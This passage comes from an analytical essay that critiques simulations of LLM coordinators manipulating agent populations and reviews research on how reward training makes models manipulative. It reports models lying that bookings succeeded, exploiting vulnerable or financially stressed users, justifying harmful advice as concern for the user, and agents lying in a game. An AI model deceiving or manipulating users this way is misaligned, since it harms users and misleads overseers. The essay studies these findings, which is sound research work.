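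The size of the autonomy term depends on the constant 0.18, which de Curtò and de Zarzà chose and do not justify with data. Since the autonomy score has no effect on what the agents do, it is easy to recalculate ECS with other values:

| Constant in the autonomy formula | Governed | Filter only | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no autonomy penalty) | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
| 0.09 | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.694 |
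| 0.18 (as published) | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |
| 0.36 | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.546 |

The unconstrained condition comes last in every row, though only barely in the first. But the governed condition beats the simple filter only if the constant is above about 0.11. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude from this comparison that hard constraints alone are insufficient. In their sensitivity analysis, the governed ECS stayed between 0.718 and 0.762 as they varied four settings (how fast exposure fades, how fast it spreads, and the average disposition and susceptibility), but they did not vary the constant, which they set at 0.18.

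The formula also does not measure autonomy from agents' behavior. It assigns the same loss of autonomy to a given amount of exposure, whether to accurate forecasts or false fire alarms. Under every account of manipulation in the previous section, those are different kinds of influence, and good reasons need not make a choice any less the agent's own. The score measures how much influence a population has absorbed. It would be a reasonable measure of manipulation only if all the influence were manipulative, or if the amount of influence were itself the harm.

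The trade-off between cooperation and autonomy also follows from the formulas. The product *es* raises cooperation in one formula and lowers autonomy in the other, so no policy in this simulation can raise cooperation through exposure without lowering autonomy. At a cooperation rate of 0.77, a small increase in *q* raises cooperation by 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.15 times that increase and lowers autonomy by 0.18 times it. Each point of cooperation gained this way therefore lowers autonomy by about 1.2 points. De Curtò and de Zarzà compare the governed and unconstrained conditions, report a loss of 1.15 points of autonomy per point of cooperation gained, and call this ratio unfavourable, but it is close to the one their formulas already imply.

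They also argue that the governed condition dominates the trade-off, because for 59 of the 100 unconstrained steps, some governed step has at least as much cooperation and more autonomy. But this compares lucky steps in the governed run with ordinary steps in the unconstrained one. With eighty agents, the governed cooperation rate varies by about 0.05 from step to step through chance alone, and it reached 0.85 at its best step. That one step beats every unconstrained step with cooperation of 0.85 or less, because autonomy is always higher in the governed run. On average, neither condition dominates, since the governed one has more autonomy but less cooperation.

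The paper gives no formulas for integrity and fairness, but both seem to depend on exposure too. In all three conditions, the shortfall in integrity is between 0.03 and 0.04 per unit of average exposure, and the shortfall in fairness is about 0.22 times the average gap between hubs and periphery. Strangely, the unconstrained population still scored 0.959 for epistemic integrity, even though it received misleading claims at every deployment. The May follow-up, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026), sets integrity to zero for any misleading policy, which makes the whole ECS zero. Under that rule, the unconstrained population would score zero instead of 0.645. It ranks worst under either rule, but the size of its deficit depends heavily on how integrity is scored.

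### Who chose fear

In the March paper's experiment, Llama's own proposals consistently used a moral theme and factual claims. The experimenters' program added the fear policies to the pool, and a fixed rule selected them. The experiment therefore does not show a language model selecting fear because it had learned that fear works, although the paper's introduction describes an unconstrained model that readily selects fear.

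The follow-up describes a nearly identical procedure. Its pool holds the model's proposal, a more intense and a less intense version of that proposal, and up to three injected policies, including a misleading fear policy with an intensity of 0.88 to 0.95. Its unconstrained rule favours intensity and has no term for theme. If the March program works the same way, the selector chose fear because the experimenters had made the fear policy the most intense one available, and an equally intense moral appeal would have been just as likely to be chosen.

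The March paper describes a test in which 70% of candidates violate the rules, but the filter rejected 23 of 60, or 38%. The 70% makes more sense as the chance of adding each of three manipulative policies, which would make about two of the six candidates in each pool manipulative.

All 23 rejected candidates in the audit log also had an intensity above 0.80. Ten used fear, ten made misleading claims and six exaggerated, with some overlap. A limit on intensity alone would have rejected the same 23, so the bans on fear and false claims made no difference in this run. A harder test would include less intense deception, such as a misleading policy with an intensity of 0.50. The filter would catch that policy if it were labelled "misleading" on its form, but the proposer fills in the form, and a manipulative proposer has good reason to write "factual".

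A further problem affects the comparison between conditions. The governed population differs from the others in which policies it received, in the size of each dose and in how quickly exposure faded. The paper lists all three as causes of its low exposure but never separates them. A rough calculation can, because exposure settles at a level roughly proportional to the dose divided by the rate of fading:

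- Governed: 0.57 × 0.70 / 0.09 = 4.4
- Filter only: 0.64 / 0.06 = 10.7

Here 0.57 and 0.64 are the average intensities that the two selectors chose. The calculated ratio is 2.4, close to the reported ratio of 2.7 between the two exposures. Choosing gentler policies accounts for a factor of only 1.12. The smaller dose and faster fading account for a factor of 2.1, and a program could apply both to any policy, including a fear policy.

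So the extra selection stage accounts for little of the difference in exposure, although it is supposed to explain why the governed condition beats the filter. Measuring what each part contributes would require running every selector with and without the reduced dose and faster fading, which takes six conditions instead of three. The comparison between filter-only and unconstrained is cleaner, since neither seems to get the reduced dose. In that comparison, the filter cut exposure to less than a third of the unconstrained level and lowered cooperation by seven percentage points.

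### Why cooperation exceeds the formula

The cooperation formula doesn't reproduce the reported rates if dispositions stay at their initial values. The second column below gives the rate for an average agent with the reported exposure and the initial disposition of 0.42. The last column gives the disposition that agent would need to match the reported rate.

| Condition | Rate from the formula | Reported rate | Disposition needed |
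|---|---|---|---|
| Governed | 0.67 | 0.770 | 0.66 |
| Filter only | 0.69 | 0.802 | 0.70 |
| Unconstrained | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.76 |

All three reported rates are about ten points too high. Differences between agents can't explain this, because the curve flattens towards the top, so variation around the average slightly lowers the overall rate. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the last fifteen steps contain 1,200 decisions per run, enough to estimate the rate to within about three points, and the five-seed averages are nearly as high.

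The obvious explanation is that dispositions rise during the run. The paper writes disposition with a time index, which suggests that it changes, but gives no rule for changing it. The sensitivity analysis is better evidence. When de Curtò and de Zarzà raised the initial average disposition from 0.20 to 0.70, the governed ECS rose only from 0.718 to 0.762. If dispositions were fixed, the formula would give cooperation rates of about 0.56 and 0.78 for those two starting values, and ECS of roughly 0.54 and 0.75. Populations that started far apart must therefore have ended up close together, so either dispositions drift or something else in the program has the same effect.

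In the July study of hubs and themes, de Curtò and colleagues do print such a rule, for a simulation with almost the same formula and slightly different constants. After each step, an agent that cooperated moves 3% of the way towards a disposition of 1. An agent that defected loses 3% of its disposition and a further 0.01. Since most agents cooperate most of the time, the population drifts upward. With messages aimed at hubs, the average disposition rose from 0.449 to 0.739 over 100 steps, which is close to what the March results require. This is evidence by analogy, but the March paper links to public code that would show whether its simulation uses the same rule.

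Drift matters because the autonomy score doesn't measure it. Suppose the unconstrained coordinator stops sending messages after step 100. If exposure then fades by 6% per step and spreads no further, about 95% of it is gone after fifty steps and the autonomy score is back above 0.99. But the agents' disposition is still well above the 0.42 they started with. While it remains near 0.76, they cooperate about 79% of the time with no exposure, compared with 65% before the first message. An observer who had known them at the start might say the messages had changed them, even though their autonomy score has almost fully recovered.

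The coordinator would not cause all of that change. Under the July rule, agents become more cooperative by cooperating, even if nobody sends them messages, and few people would call that a loss of autonomy. The concern is the difference between a population that has received fear messages and one left alone, so measuring it requires both populations.

### The missing run without messages

The March paper reports no run without influence, but in the July study, uninfluenced agents reached a cooperation rate of 0.745 over five seeds. The language model's policies raised the rate to 0.826, and a hand-written policy that gave hubs each dose of influence in a burst raised it to 0.906. Most of the cooperation in that simulated society therefore did not come from the messages.

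The March paper's cooperation formula and the July rule for drift can be combined to estimate how much the agents in the March paper would have cooperated without exposure. Tracking the average agent step by step from a disposition of 0.42 gives a cooperation rate of about 0.74 in the last fifteen steps. Without exposure, the autonomy score is exactly 1. Integrity and fairness should also be 1 if they depend on exposure as they appear to, so the ECS would equal the cooperation rate.

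The governed condition, with its filter, penalties and reduced dose, averaged 0.737 on ECS over five seeds. By this estimate, a coordinator that sent nothing would have done as well. The estimate uses a rule from another program and could be off by a few points, but the governed condition and the simple filter differ by only a few points. Even if dispositions didn't drift at all, a silent coordinator would score about 0.65, as good as the unconstrained condition.

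The paper's comparison of two threat levels suggests the same thing. With few manipulative candidates in the pool, the governed selector chose gentler policies. Average intensity fell from 0.57 to 0.45 and average exposure from 0.135 to 0.115. Cooperation changed only slightly, from 0.770 to 0.766, and ECS stayed at 0.741. De Curtò and de Zarzà read this as resilience against manipulative candidates. It could equally mean that governed messages are so weak that it hardly matters which one the selector sends.

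Governance is still useful if some influence is going to happen anyway, because a population with an exposure of 0.135 has been influenced less than one with an exposure of 1.235. But the gain in ECS then comes from influencing people less, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the better-chosen messages did any good.

### Does the simulation contain a manipulative equilibrium?

De Curtò and de Zarzà say that the unconstrained condition demonstrates a manipulative equilibrium. Cooperation in that condition is high and fairly stable, varying by about 0.03 around 0.873 at the end of the run.

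The unconstrained population is in a steady state in a loose sense. Every ten steps the coordinator intervenes again, autonomy falls, and then it partly recovers before the next intervention. This cycle keeps autonomy at about the same level for as long as the coordinator continues. It isn't an equilibrium in the usual game-theoretic sense, where no agent could do better by changing its own choice, because the agents' decisions don't depend on what they earn.

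It is harder to tell whether manipulation *sustains* the cooperation, because de Curtò and de Zarzà did not test what happens when the messages stop. According to the formula, removing all exposure at the end of the run would lower cooperation from 0.87 to about 0.79 if dispositions had risen to 0.76. A further decline towards the level of the silent population would take many more steps. So about eight points depend on current exposure, perhaps another five depend on the effect of earlier messages on dispositions, and the remaining 74 would probably have been there without any messages.

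It is also doubtful that this influence is manipulation in the sense of the previous section. The agents have no beliefs that a false alarm could corrupt and no reasoning that it could bypass. The program represents both a fear policy and a moral appeal as a number added to the agents' exposure. The two differ in their labels and in whatever size the program gives that number. A simulated household can't notice that the transformer is cool, or remember that the fire it was warned about last week never happened.

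The simulation shows that the condition with the most cooperation can also be the one with all ten fear policies and nine times the governed exposure. The same would be true of any simulation in which the strongest policy also has the worst label. Whether fear really is the strongest policy depends on how its targets respond, and agents that read the message might refuse.

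## The same experiment with agents that can reject the message

In the May follow-up, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, de Curtò and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to let each agent read messages and object to them. They kept the three selectors and the network with hubs, but cut the population to thirty agents and the run to fifty steps. Every five steps, the selector picked a policy, the same Llama model turned it into a message of two or three sentences, and six agents received it.

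### How one agent decides

Each agent is a pragmatist, idealist, skeptic, conformist, strategist or opportunist. Its type gives it a bias for or against cooperating, from +0.10 for idealists to −0.15 for opportunists. Type also affects resistance, which averages 0.30 but is 0.20 higher for skeptics and 0.15 lower for conformists.

The program starts with a base probability of cooperating. It adds the bias to the agent's disposition, which averages 0.45, then adjusts for what the neighbours do, whether anyone has exploited the agent, how its earnings compare and how long the game has lasted. If the agent has received a message, the language model reads it in character and returns a number between −0.30 and +0.30 for how far the message shifts its willingness to cooperate. The program then calculates

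P = base + shift × (1 − resistance)

and draws the agent's choice at random with that probability. A shift below −0.05 counts as backlash.

Suppose a pragmatist household agent has a disposition of 0.45 and loses 0.10 because a neighbour exploited it, so its base is 0.35. It reads the false fire alarm, finds it manipulative and returns −0.20. With a resistance of 0.30, its probability of cooperating falls to 0.35 − 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.21. If it had read the honest forecast and returned +0.10, the probability would have risen to 0.42.

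A skeptic with a resistance of 0.50 would move by only half of the language model's rating, in either direction. "Resistance" in this formula therefore makes an agent less responsive to every message, including by weakening its objection to a bad one. The agent can tell good messages from bad ones only through the language model's rating.

The language model never chooses whether to cooperate. De Curtò and colleagues separated the rating from the choice because models trained on human feedback tend to cooperate anyway, and that tendency would have hidden the effect of the messages.

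### Manipulation no longer raises cooperation

The table gives averages over the last twenty steps of the main run, with the averages of a five-seed replication in brackets.

| Measure | Governed | Filter only | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.300 (0.275) | 0.297 (0.269) | 0.277 (0.257) |
| Backlash | 0.317 (0.309) | 0.292 (0.425) | 0.433 (0.605) |
| Autonomy | 0.728 (0.725) | 0.708 (0.758) | 0.856 (0.842) |
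| Integrity | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.000 (0.071) |
| Fairness | 0.823 (0.825) | 0.812 (0.826) | 0.848 (0.816) |
| ECS | 0.176 (0.163) | 0.169 (0.167) | 0.000 (0.011) |

For comparison, de Curtò and colleagues ran the governed and unconstrained selectors on formula-driven agents like those in the original simulation. Manipulation raised cooperation among these agents to 0.922, nineteen points above the 0.728 reached under governance. When agents could object, manipulation produced two points less cooperation than governance. The success of fear in the original simulation thus seems to have depended on the agents being unable to reject the message.

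Cooperation under governance also fell, from 0.728 to 0.300, although those agents accepted most of the messages they read. Much of the drop must therefore come from other differences between the two kinds of agent, namely the new base probability and the limit on a message's effect. Even if all six readers returned the maximum of +0.30, average resistance would reduce it to 0.21, and cooperation across the population would rise by only about four percentage points before any neighbours copied them.

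De Curtò and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation in the unconstrained condition to backlash, which is plausible, but a gap of 0.023 is too small to show it. The last twenty steps of a run contain only 600 decisions, so chance could produce a gap of that size between two identical populations. Over five seeds, the 95% interval for the difference in cooperation runs from −0.024 to 0.057. The difference in backlash is clearer because the five-seed intervals don't overlap, but it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

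It is also unclear whether the governed messages helped. The base probability was supposed to produce cooperation of 45–55%, but every condition ended far below that, and there is again no run without messages for comparison. The most resistant agents, the skeptics, never received a message in the governed run, because the selector prioritized hubs and agents that bridge different parts of the network, and the skeptics happened to be neither.

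### What the agents objected to

Governed messages carried the tag "Community-approved message", while fearful or misleading messages in the unconstrained condition carried "URGENT WARNING". De Curtò and colleagues added the tags so that agents could respond differently to transparent and aggressive messaging, but some of the backlash could therefore be a response to the tag. The readers' instructions also defined a negative number as meaning that the message "felt manipulative", which encourages a model to give one when it sees a warning in capitals.

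Labels can change how models rate a text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models' agreement with a statement changed when they were told that a person or a language model had written it. Agreement changed by less than 1%, far less than the gap in backlash, but "a person" is also a much blander label than "URGENT WARNING". Repeating the experiment with the tags swapped would show how much the tags matter.

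It is even less certain that the agents objected to falsehood. The instructions for writing the messages require a persuasive text that matches a given theme and intensity, but don't specify whether its claims should be true. De Curtò and colleagues don't report checking the messages against the facts of the game. Unlike a household agent, which could find out that the transformer was cool, these agents had no comparable fact to look up. They may have reacted to an alarming tone, which would help them against crude manipulators but not much against those who write calmly.

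### The autonomy paradox

Autonomy was higher under manipulation (0.856) than under governed, factual messages (0.728). De Curtò and colleagues call this the "autonomy paradox". The result held in the replication, where every unconstrained run scored higher on autonomy than every governed one.

The explanation lies in how they score autonomy. The original formula of de Curtò and de Zarzà subtracted points for accumulated exposure. The new one is

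A = 1 − 0.35 × persuasion rate − 0.15 × backlash rate.

The results table omits the persuasion rates, but we can calculate them from the formula. The governed condition lost 0.272 points of autonomy. Backlash accounts for 0.15 × 0.317 = 0.048 of that, and dividing the remaining 0.224 by 0.35 gives a persuasion rate of 64%. The same calculation gives 23% for the unconstrained condition. The governed condition's factual messages persuaded readers almost three times as often, and the formula counts persuasion as a loss of autonomy.

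Under this formula, a household that believes an accurate forecast and waits to charge the car loses more than twice as much autonomy as one that reacts against a false alarm. De Curtò and colleagues treat any large shift, positive or negative, as a departure from the agent's autonomous baseline. On that view, an agent is most autonomous when nothing it reads affects it. But an agent that acts on its own goals has good reason to change its plans when it learns something relevant.

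*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) gives a practical reason to treat the two kinds of persuasion differently. An agent has to accept good arguments as well as resist bad ones, and models trained only to resist bad arguments got worse at accepting good ones. Such a model could still get an excellent autonomy score from the May formula.

If being convinced by a factual message carries no penalty, the governed score becomes 1 − 0.15 × 0.317 = 0.952, the unconstrained score stays at 0.856, and the paradox disappears. This governed score is probably too high, since a message labeled "factual" need not contain a good reason, and nearly a third of readings in the governed condition still ended in backlash. But the change shows that the paradox comes from giving every kind of persuasion the same penalty.

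The autonomy scores of the two kinds of agent are not comparable either. The scoring formula can't give less than 0.50, even if every reader is both persuaded and hostile, yet the paper lists 0.322 for formula-driven agents under manipulation. Those agents must have been scored differently.

### Whether the agents' own resistance is enough

De Curtò and colleagues conclude from the ECS of zero that a system can't rely on its agents to defend its integrity. Their experiment could hardly have led to any other conclusion, because the program sets integrity by the policy's label, giving 1 for factual claims, 0.2 for exaggerated ones and 0 for misleading ones. If a coordinator sends a false fire alarm and every household dismisses it, integrity is still zero, and so is the ECS, because integrity is one of the factors multiplied to calculate it.

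The same problem affects the experiment in which they raised average resistance from 0.10 to 0.70. The unconstrained ECS necessarily stayed at zero. The governed ECS rose from 0.174 to 0.183, which they interpret as a sign that filtering and resistance reinforce each other, because more resistant agents push back harder against manipulation. But backlash in the unconstrained condition fell slightly, from 0.467 to 0.458. The 0.009 rise in governed ECS is also small compared with the uncertainty in the five-seed average, whose 95% interval runs from 0.150 to 0.174. Repeating the comparison with five different language models couldn't resolve this question, since the choice of model has no effect on the label.

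To their credit, de Curtò and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the scoring rule. They applied several rules to the same five-seed data:

| Scoring rule | Governed score minus unconstrained score |
|---|---|
| Product of all four terms (ECS) | +0.153 |
| Plain average of the four terms | +0.210 |
| Weighted average (cooperation 40%, integrity 30%, autonomy 20%, fairness 10%) | +0.264 |
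| Product, with 0.5 instead of 0 for misleading claims | +0.076 |
| Product without integrity | −0.012 |

The advantage comes from integrity, and they are right that it doesn't come from multiplying the terms. In the plain average, the difference in integrity contributes +0.233 and the other three terms together contribute −0.023. The governed condition has slightly more cooperation and fairness, but its lower score from the autonomy formula more than cancels that out.

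They reply that leaving out integrity amounts to declaring factual integrity ethically irrelevant, which is a value choice and not a failure of robustness. This is fair, because a coordinator that lies to forty households has done something wrong even if nobody believes it. Akbulut and colleagues want to count this kind of process harm. One can defend ECS as a grade for the coordinator's conduct, but it can't also show how well the agents defended themselves against the coordinator's messages.

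Finding that out would require a measure of integrity that depends on what happened to the agents. The published averages allow a rough version, in which integrity is 1 minus the share of readings in which a manipulative message persuaded the reader. Over five seeds, manipulative messages persuaded about 19% of the time, so integrity would be about 0.81 and the unconstrained ECS about 0.14, close to the governed 0.16. If being convinced by a factual message also stopped counting against autonomy, the governed score would rise to about 0.22. The filter would still help, but a population without one would score about two thirds as high as the governed population, instead of close to zero.

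That estimate takes the agents' ratings at face value, but there is good evidence that ratings make agents look more resistant to bad advice than they are. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing a good deal among listings that included a scam, and picking the right fix for insecure code. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With a malicious adviser, success fell by about 41 percentage points. Yet the models could recognise bad advice when asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, giving malicious advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice +0.54.

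The agents in the May experiment can't fail this way, because the program always collects a rating first and then adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating to match. An agent that rates a message as manipulative therefore becomes less likely to comply. The personality types are another reason for caution, because *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that assigning a persona to a model changed how it described itself but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did. A model playing a skeptic may say that a message did not persuade it and still act on the message.

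The model behind these agents, Llama 3.3 70B, also gave in easily to pressure in another study. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pressed models to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave in in 96–100% of conversations, although it changed a correct answer only 4% of the time when the user simply asked it to double-check. But when Basta and colleagues made the same model a customer-support agent that was allowed to change account details only for verified users, it never broke the rule in 960 conversations without valid verification. It seems to have resisted pressure much better when it had a definite rule and a system message showing whether the user was verified than when it had to judge for itself who was right.

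So the conclusion that agents need outside protection is probably correct, at least for agents like these. But the evidence comes from experiments that record what models do under pressure, and the ECS of zero doesn't add to that evidence.

### The filter and the penalty stage

The May experiment shows more clearly which part of the governance matters. The governed and filter-only selectors again share one hard filter, and only the governed selector adds penalties. In the original simulation, the governed selector did slightly better, but it also had smaller doses and faster fading. The May description of the readers mentions no such reduction, and the advantage disappeared. Over five seeds, filter-only scored 0.167 and governed 0.163, with no significant difference on any measure.

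De Curtò and colleagues accept this and attribute the result to the hard filter, which reverses the March paper's claim that hard constraints alone are insufficient. They still see a benefit in the penalty stage, because on 2,000 artificial pools of candidates it chose policies with an average intensity of 0.70 instead of 0.80 and a manipulation risk of 0 instead of 0.30. But the selector's formula subtracts points for risk, so it should be expected to do well on a risk score. The gentler choices made no measurable difference among the agents who read the messages.

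The filter was easy to apply because all the manipulative candidates were honestly labeled. When the experimenters lowered the chance of adding each manipulative candidate from 65% to 15%, the share of candidates the filter rejected fell from 41.7% to 5.0%, and every other reported result stayed the same to three decimal places. The language model that proposed policies could not have written a dishonest or openly manipulative one, because its instructions allowed only "FACTUAL" in the field for claims and left fear off the list of themes. Like the March experiment, this one therefore can't show whether a coordinator rewarded for cooperation would come up with such policies by itself.

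## Why a system trained to succeed may learn to manipulate

A system can learn to manipulate during training even if nobody asks it to or gives it manipulative policies to choose from. The risk arises when the training objective rewards a response from the target, manipulation can change that response, and the objective doesn't account for harm to the target.

In this kind of training, the model writes several messages, the training program records the response to each, and an update makes the model more likely to write messages like the successful ones. The model can therefore learn to manipulate without planning to. If it happens to write that the transformer looks hot and more households than usual cut their electricity use, later versions will mention hot transformers more often.

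### Three messages and a penalty

Suppose the coordinator of the forty households can send one of three messages, and a reviewer rates each message for manipulation from 0 to 10. The coordinator's score is the number of households that cut back, minus a penalty of λ times the message's rating.

| Message | Households that cut back | Manipulation rating | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1.5 | Score at λ = 3 |
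|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real forecast | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Open shaming | 30 | 2 | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| False fire alarm | 34 | 6 | 34 | 25 | 16 |

Without a penalty, the fire alarm scores best, and it stays ahead until λ reaches 1, where it ties with shaming at 28. Shaming then scores best until λ reaches 2, and the forecast scores best above that. A penalty large enough to stop the lie can therefore still leave the coordinator choosing a milder manipulation. If the reviewer doesn't recognise shaming as manipulative and rates it 0, shaming beats the forecast by 30 to 26 at any penalty.

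The incentive also depends on how the targets respond. If most households ignored alarms, the forecast could win with no penalty at all.

### When influence changes the judge

If the households rated the messages at the end of the summer, in place of a reviewer, the messages might already have influenced their ratings. A summer of fire alarms may have made them anxious, and anxious households may be grateful for alarms. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of sequential decisions score every step with one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's current "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The best policy by the person's present standards may then be bad by the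 standards they hold later.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but once he believes in conspiracies he rates each further dose at +100. If doing nothing earns 0 and each step counts by Bob's view at the time, showing him conspiracies for *H* steps earns

−100 + 100(*H* − 1),

which is positive for any *H* above 2. The best policy is therefore to convert him, even though the standard sounds respectful because it always counts what Bob wants now.

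Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards:

| Whose view counts | Where the standard fails |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | It rewards converting Bob. |
| The person's view at the end | It ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over a single step. |
| The person's view at the start | It can lock a person in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the system should draw him back. |
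| The views the person would have held without the system | The system can't help the person improve on those views, and may still push them towards other views. |
| The person's view at each moment, with a ban on changing how their views would develop | In many cases the only policy left is to do nothing. |
| The person's view of the next step only | Some influence pays immediately, such as clickbait. |
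| One view that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can turn the person against it. |
| Every view the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the system worse than its absence | In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. |

Helping someone act on a view can turn them against it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still goes by what he wanted at the start.

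We can't tell from the mathematics which standard is right, because the same numbers can describe both acceptable and unacceptable influence. If we replace the conspiracies in Bob's example with violin lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, the example describes a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to either accept a system that may do very little or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

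The problem is somewhat easier for household agents. If a coordinator changes an agent's apparent preferences, the people in the house can still say what they sent the agent to do. Their view is a standard that the coordinator's messages haven't influenced, provided that the coordinator doesn't also write to them.

### Training on users' approval

A model trained with an incentive to manipulate may still not learn to do it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether one would. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all their tests, and used other language models to play its users and rate its replies. After each round, they updated the model to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The experiment used about 128,000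 different conversation openings in four settings: users wanted support for a harmful habit, wanted to book a trip or a table, were unsure whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool failed and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. With users who were unsure about a harmful activity, it learned to leave out the activity's bad consequences.

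At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users with harmful habits vulnerable in this way, and the model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving the others proper advice. The 98% don't protect the rest, because the model can treat the two groups differently. Suppose that encouraging the habit gains one point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable users changes it by +0.02, and nothing in the objective opposes that small gain. The model could pick out the vulnerable users from background notes about them, even when the notes didn't call them gullible.

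Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A similar shift happens in the table of three messages when the penalty is large enough to stop the fire alarm but not the shaming.

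When a trained model could write out private reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice there by appealing to the user's well-being. An evaluator who checked that reasoning for an intention to manipulate might find only concern for the user.

The experiment had no real users. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they call the feedback in one of them unrealistic. Their results show that training can teach a model to manipulate when manipulation is rewarded, but not how often real users would reward it.

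### Training to win and training to persuade

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the more ordinary objective of winning an audience from a competitor. They used the preferences of twenty simulated audience members to train two models of similar size to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They instructed the models to stay truthful, but harmful content such as false product claims, disinformation and populist rhetoric became more common in nine of ten comparisons.

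The percentages in the abstract make the effect look larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. That is still serious for a system that writes millions of posts. The other model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training to win doesn't always make a model less truthful.

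It is also unclear how much the falsehoods helped. Under one training method, a model's rate of misrepresenting products rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but it won only 50.08% of contests against its untrained version. Human participants preferred the pitches the other model wrote after training in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That model's misrepresentation rate had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, far too little to explain the lead. Some false claims may be a side effect of a more specific and enthusiastic style. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

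Experiments with people provide stronger evidence of a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

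Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain in persuasiveness to the models' ability to produce relevant information quickly. This suggests one way accuracy could fall without any preference for lies. A model that packs more claims into each reply may run out of facts it can state reliably and start making errors. Training that rewards only changing people's minds does not discourage those errors.

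### Orders, rewards and assigned goals

Training is only one possible cause of manipulation by a model. An operator may have ordered it, for example by telling a coordinator to frighten households. Or the operator may have set an acceptable goal, such as lowering demand by six o'clock, and the model may have raised a false alarm to reach it.

Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of an instruction to manipulate from the effect of a goal. They gave the model a covert goal in both conditions, but told it to use specific manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive in the other. Comparing the two shows how much manipulation the instruction adds. Measuring what training contributes requires comparing a model before and after training, as in the experiment with simulated users.

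Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, measured how an assigned goal changes the advice customer-service assistants give. They asked 15 models to advise on everyday choices, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, and recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal. They then named the other option as the company's objective in instructions hidden from the customer. Nine open-source models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without the goal and 54.1% with it. The rate rose to 69.3% when the instructions also offered 100 points for success and told the model to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears.

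An assistant can argue for a voucher on its merits, so pushing one isn't necessarily manipulation. Jiang and colleagues therefore also counted replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept. Under the plain goal, such replies were 10.4 percentage points more common among customers who said money was extremely tight than among those who said it wasn't an issue. The corresponding figure for anxious customers was 6.7 points. In one reply, an assistant recommended the smaller voucher *because* money was tight. The company had asked only for a sale, so the models used the customers' troubles without being told to. The version with points is closer to an instruction to do so, since it directs the model's attention to the customer's fears.

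Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were an exception. The models used their situation 3.4 points less than that of customers who claimed some knowledge. So an assigned goal doesn't make these models exploit every weakness a customer mentions.

Agents can also mislead one another without being told to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents running gpt-5-mini played a sustainability game in which they built up industry and armies for up to forty turns. They drew on a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The experimenters had falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere. Each turn, the agents could announce to their neighbours whom they would attack next, if anyone.

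When agents were not given permission to lie, 44% of their announcements did not match what they did next, compared with 65% when they had explicit permission. Most mismatches were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Only 0.4–2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie, but an agent may have meant its threat and dropped it when the neighbour built up an army. Recording each agent's private plan when it makes an announcement could separate lies from changes of plan. The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying, but in those runs the agents had been given the idea of lying.

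The runs in which agents had permission to lie also ended with more of the biosphere intact. When agents had no record of their neighbours' past honesty, 46% of the biosphere remained with permission to lie and 40% without it. When they had such a record, 61% remained with permission and 54% without it. Someone who judged these societies only by the state of the shared resource would have preferred the less honest ones.

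### Safety training and the cost of being caught

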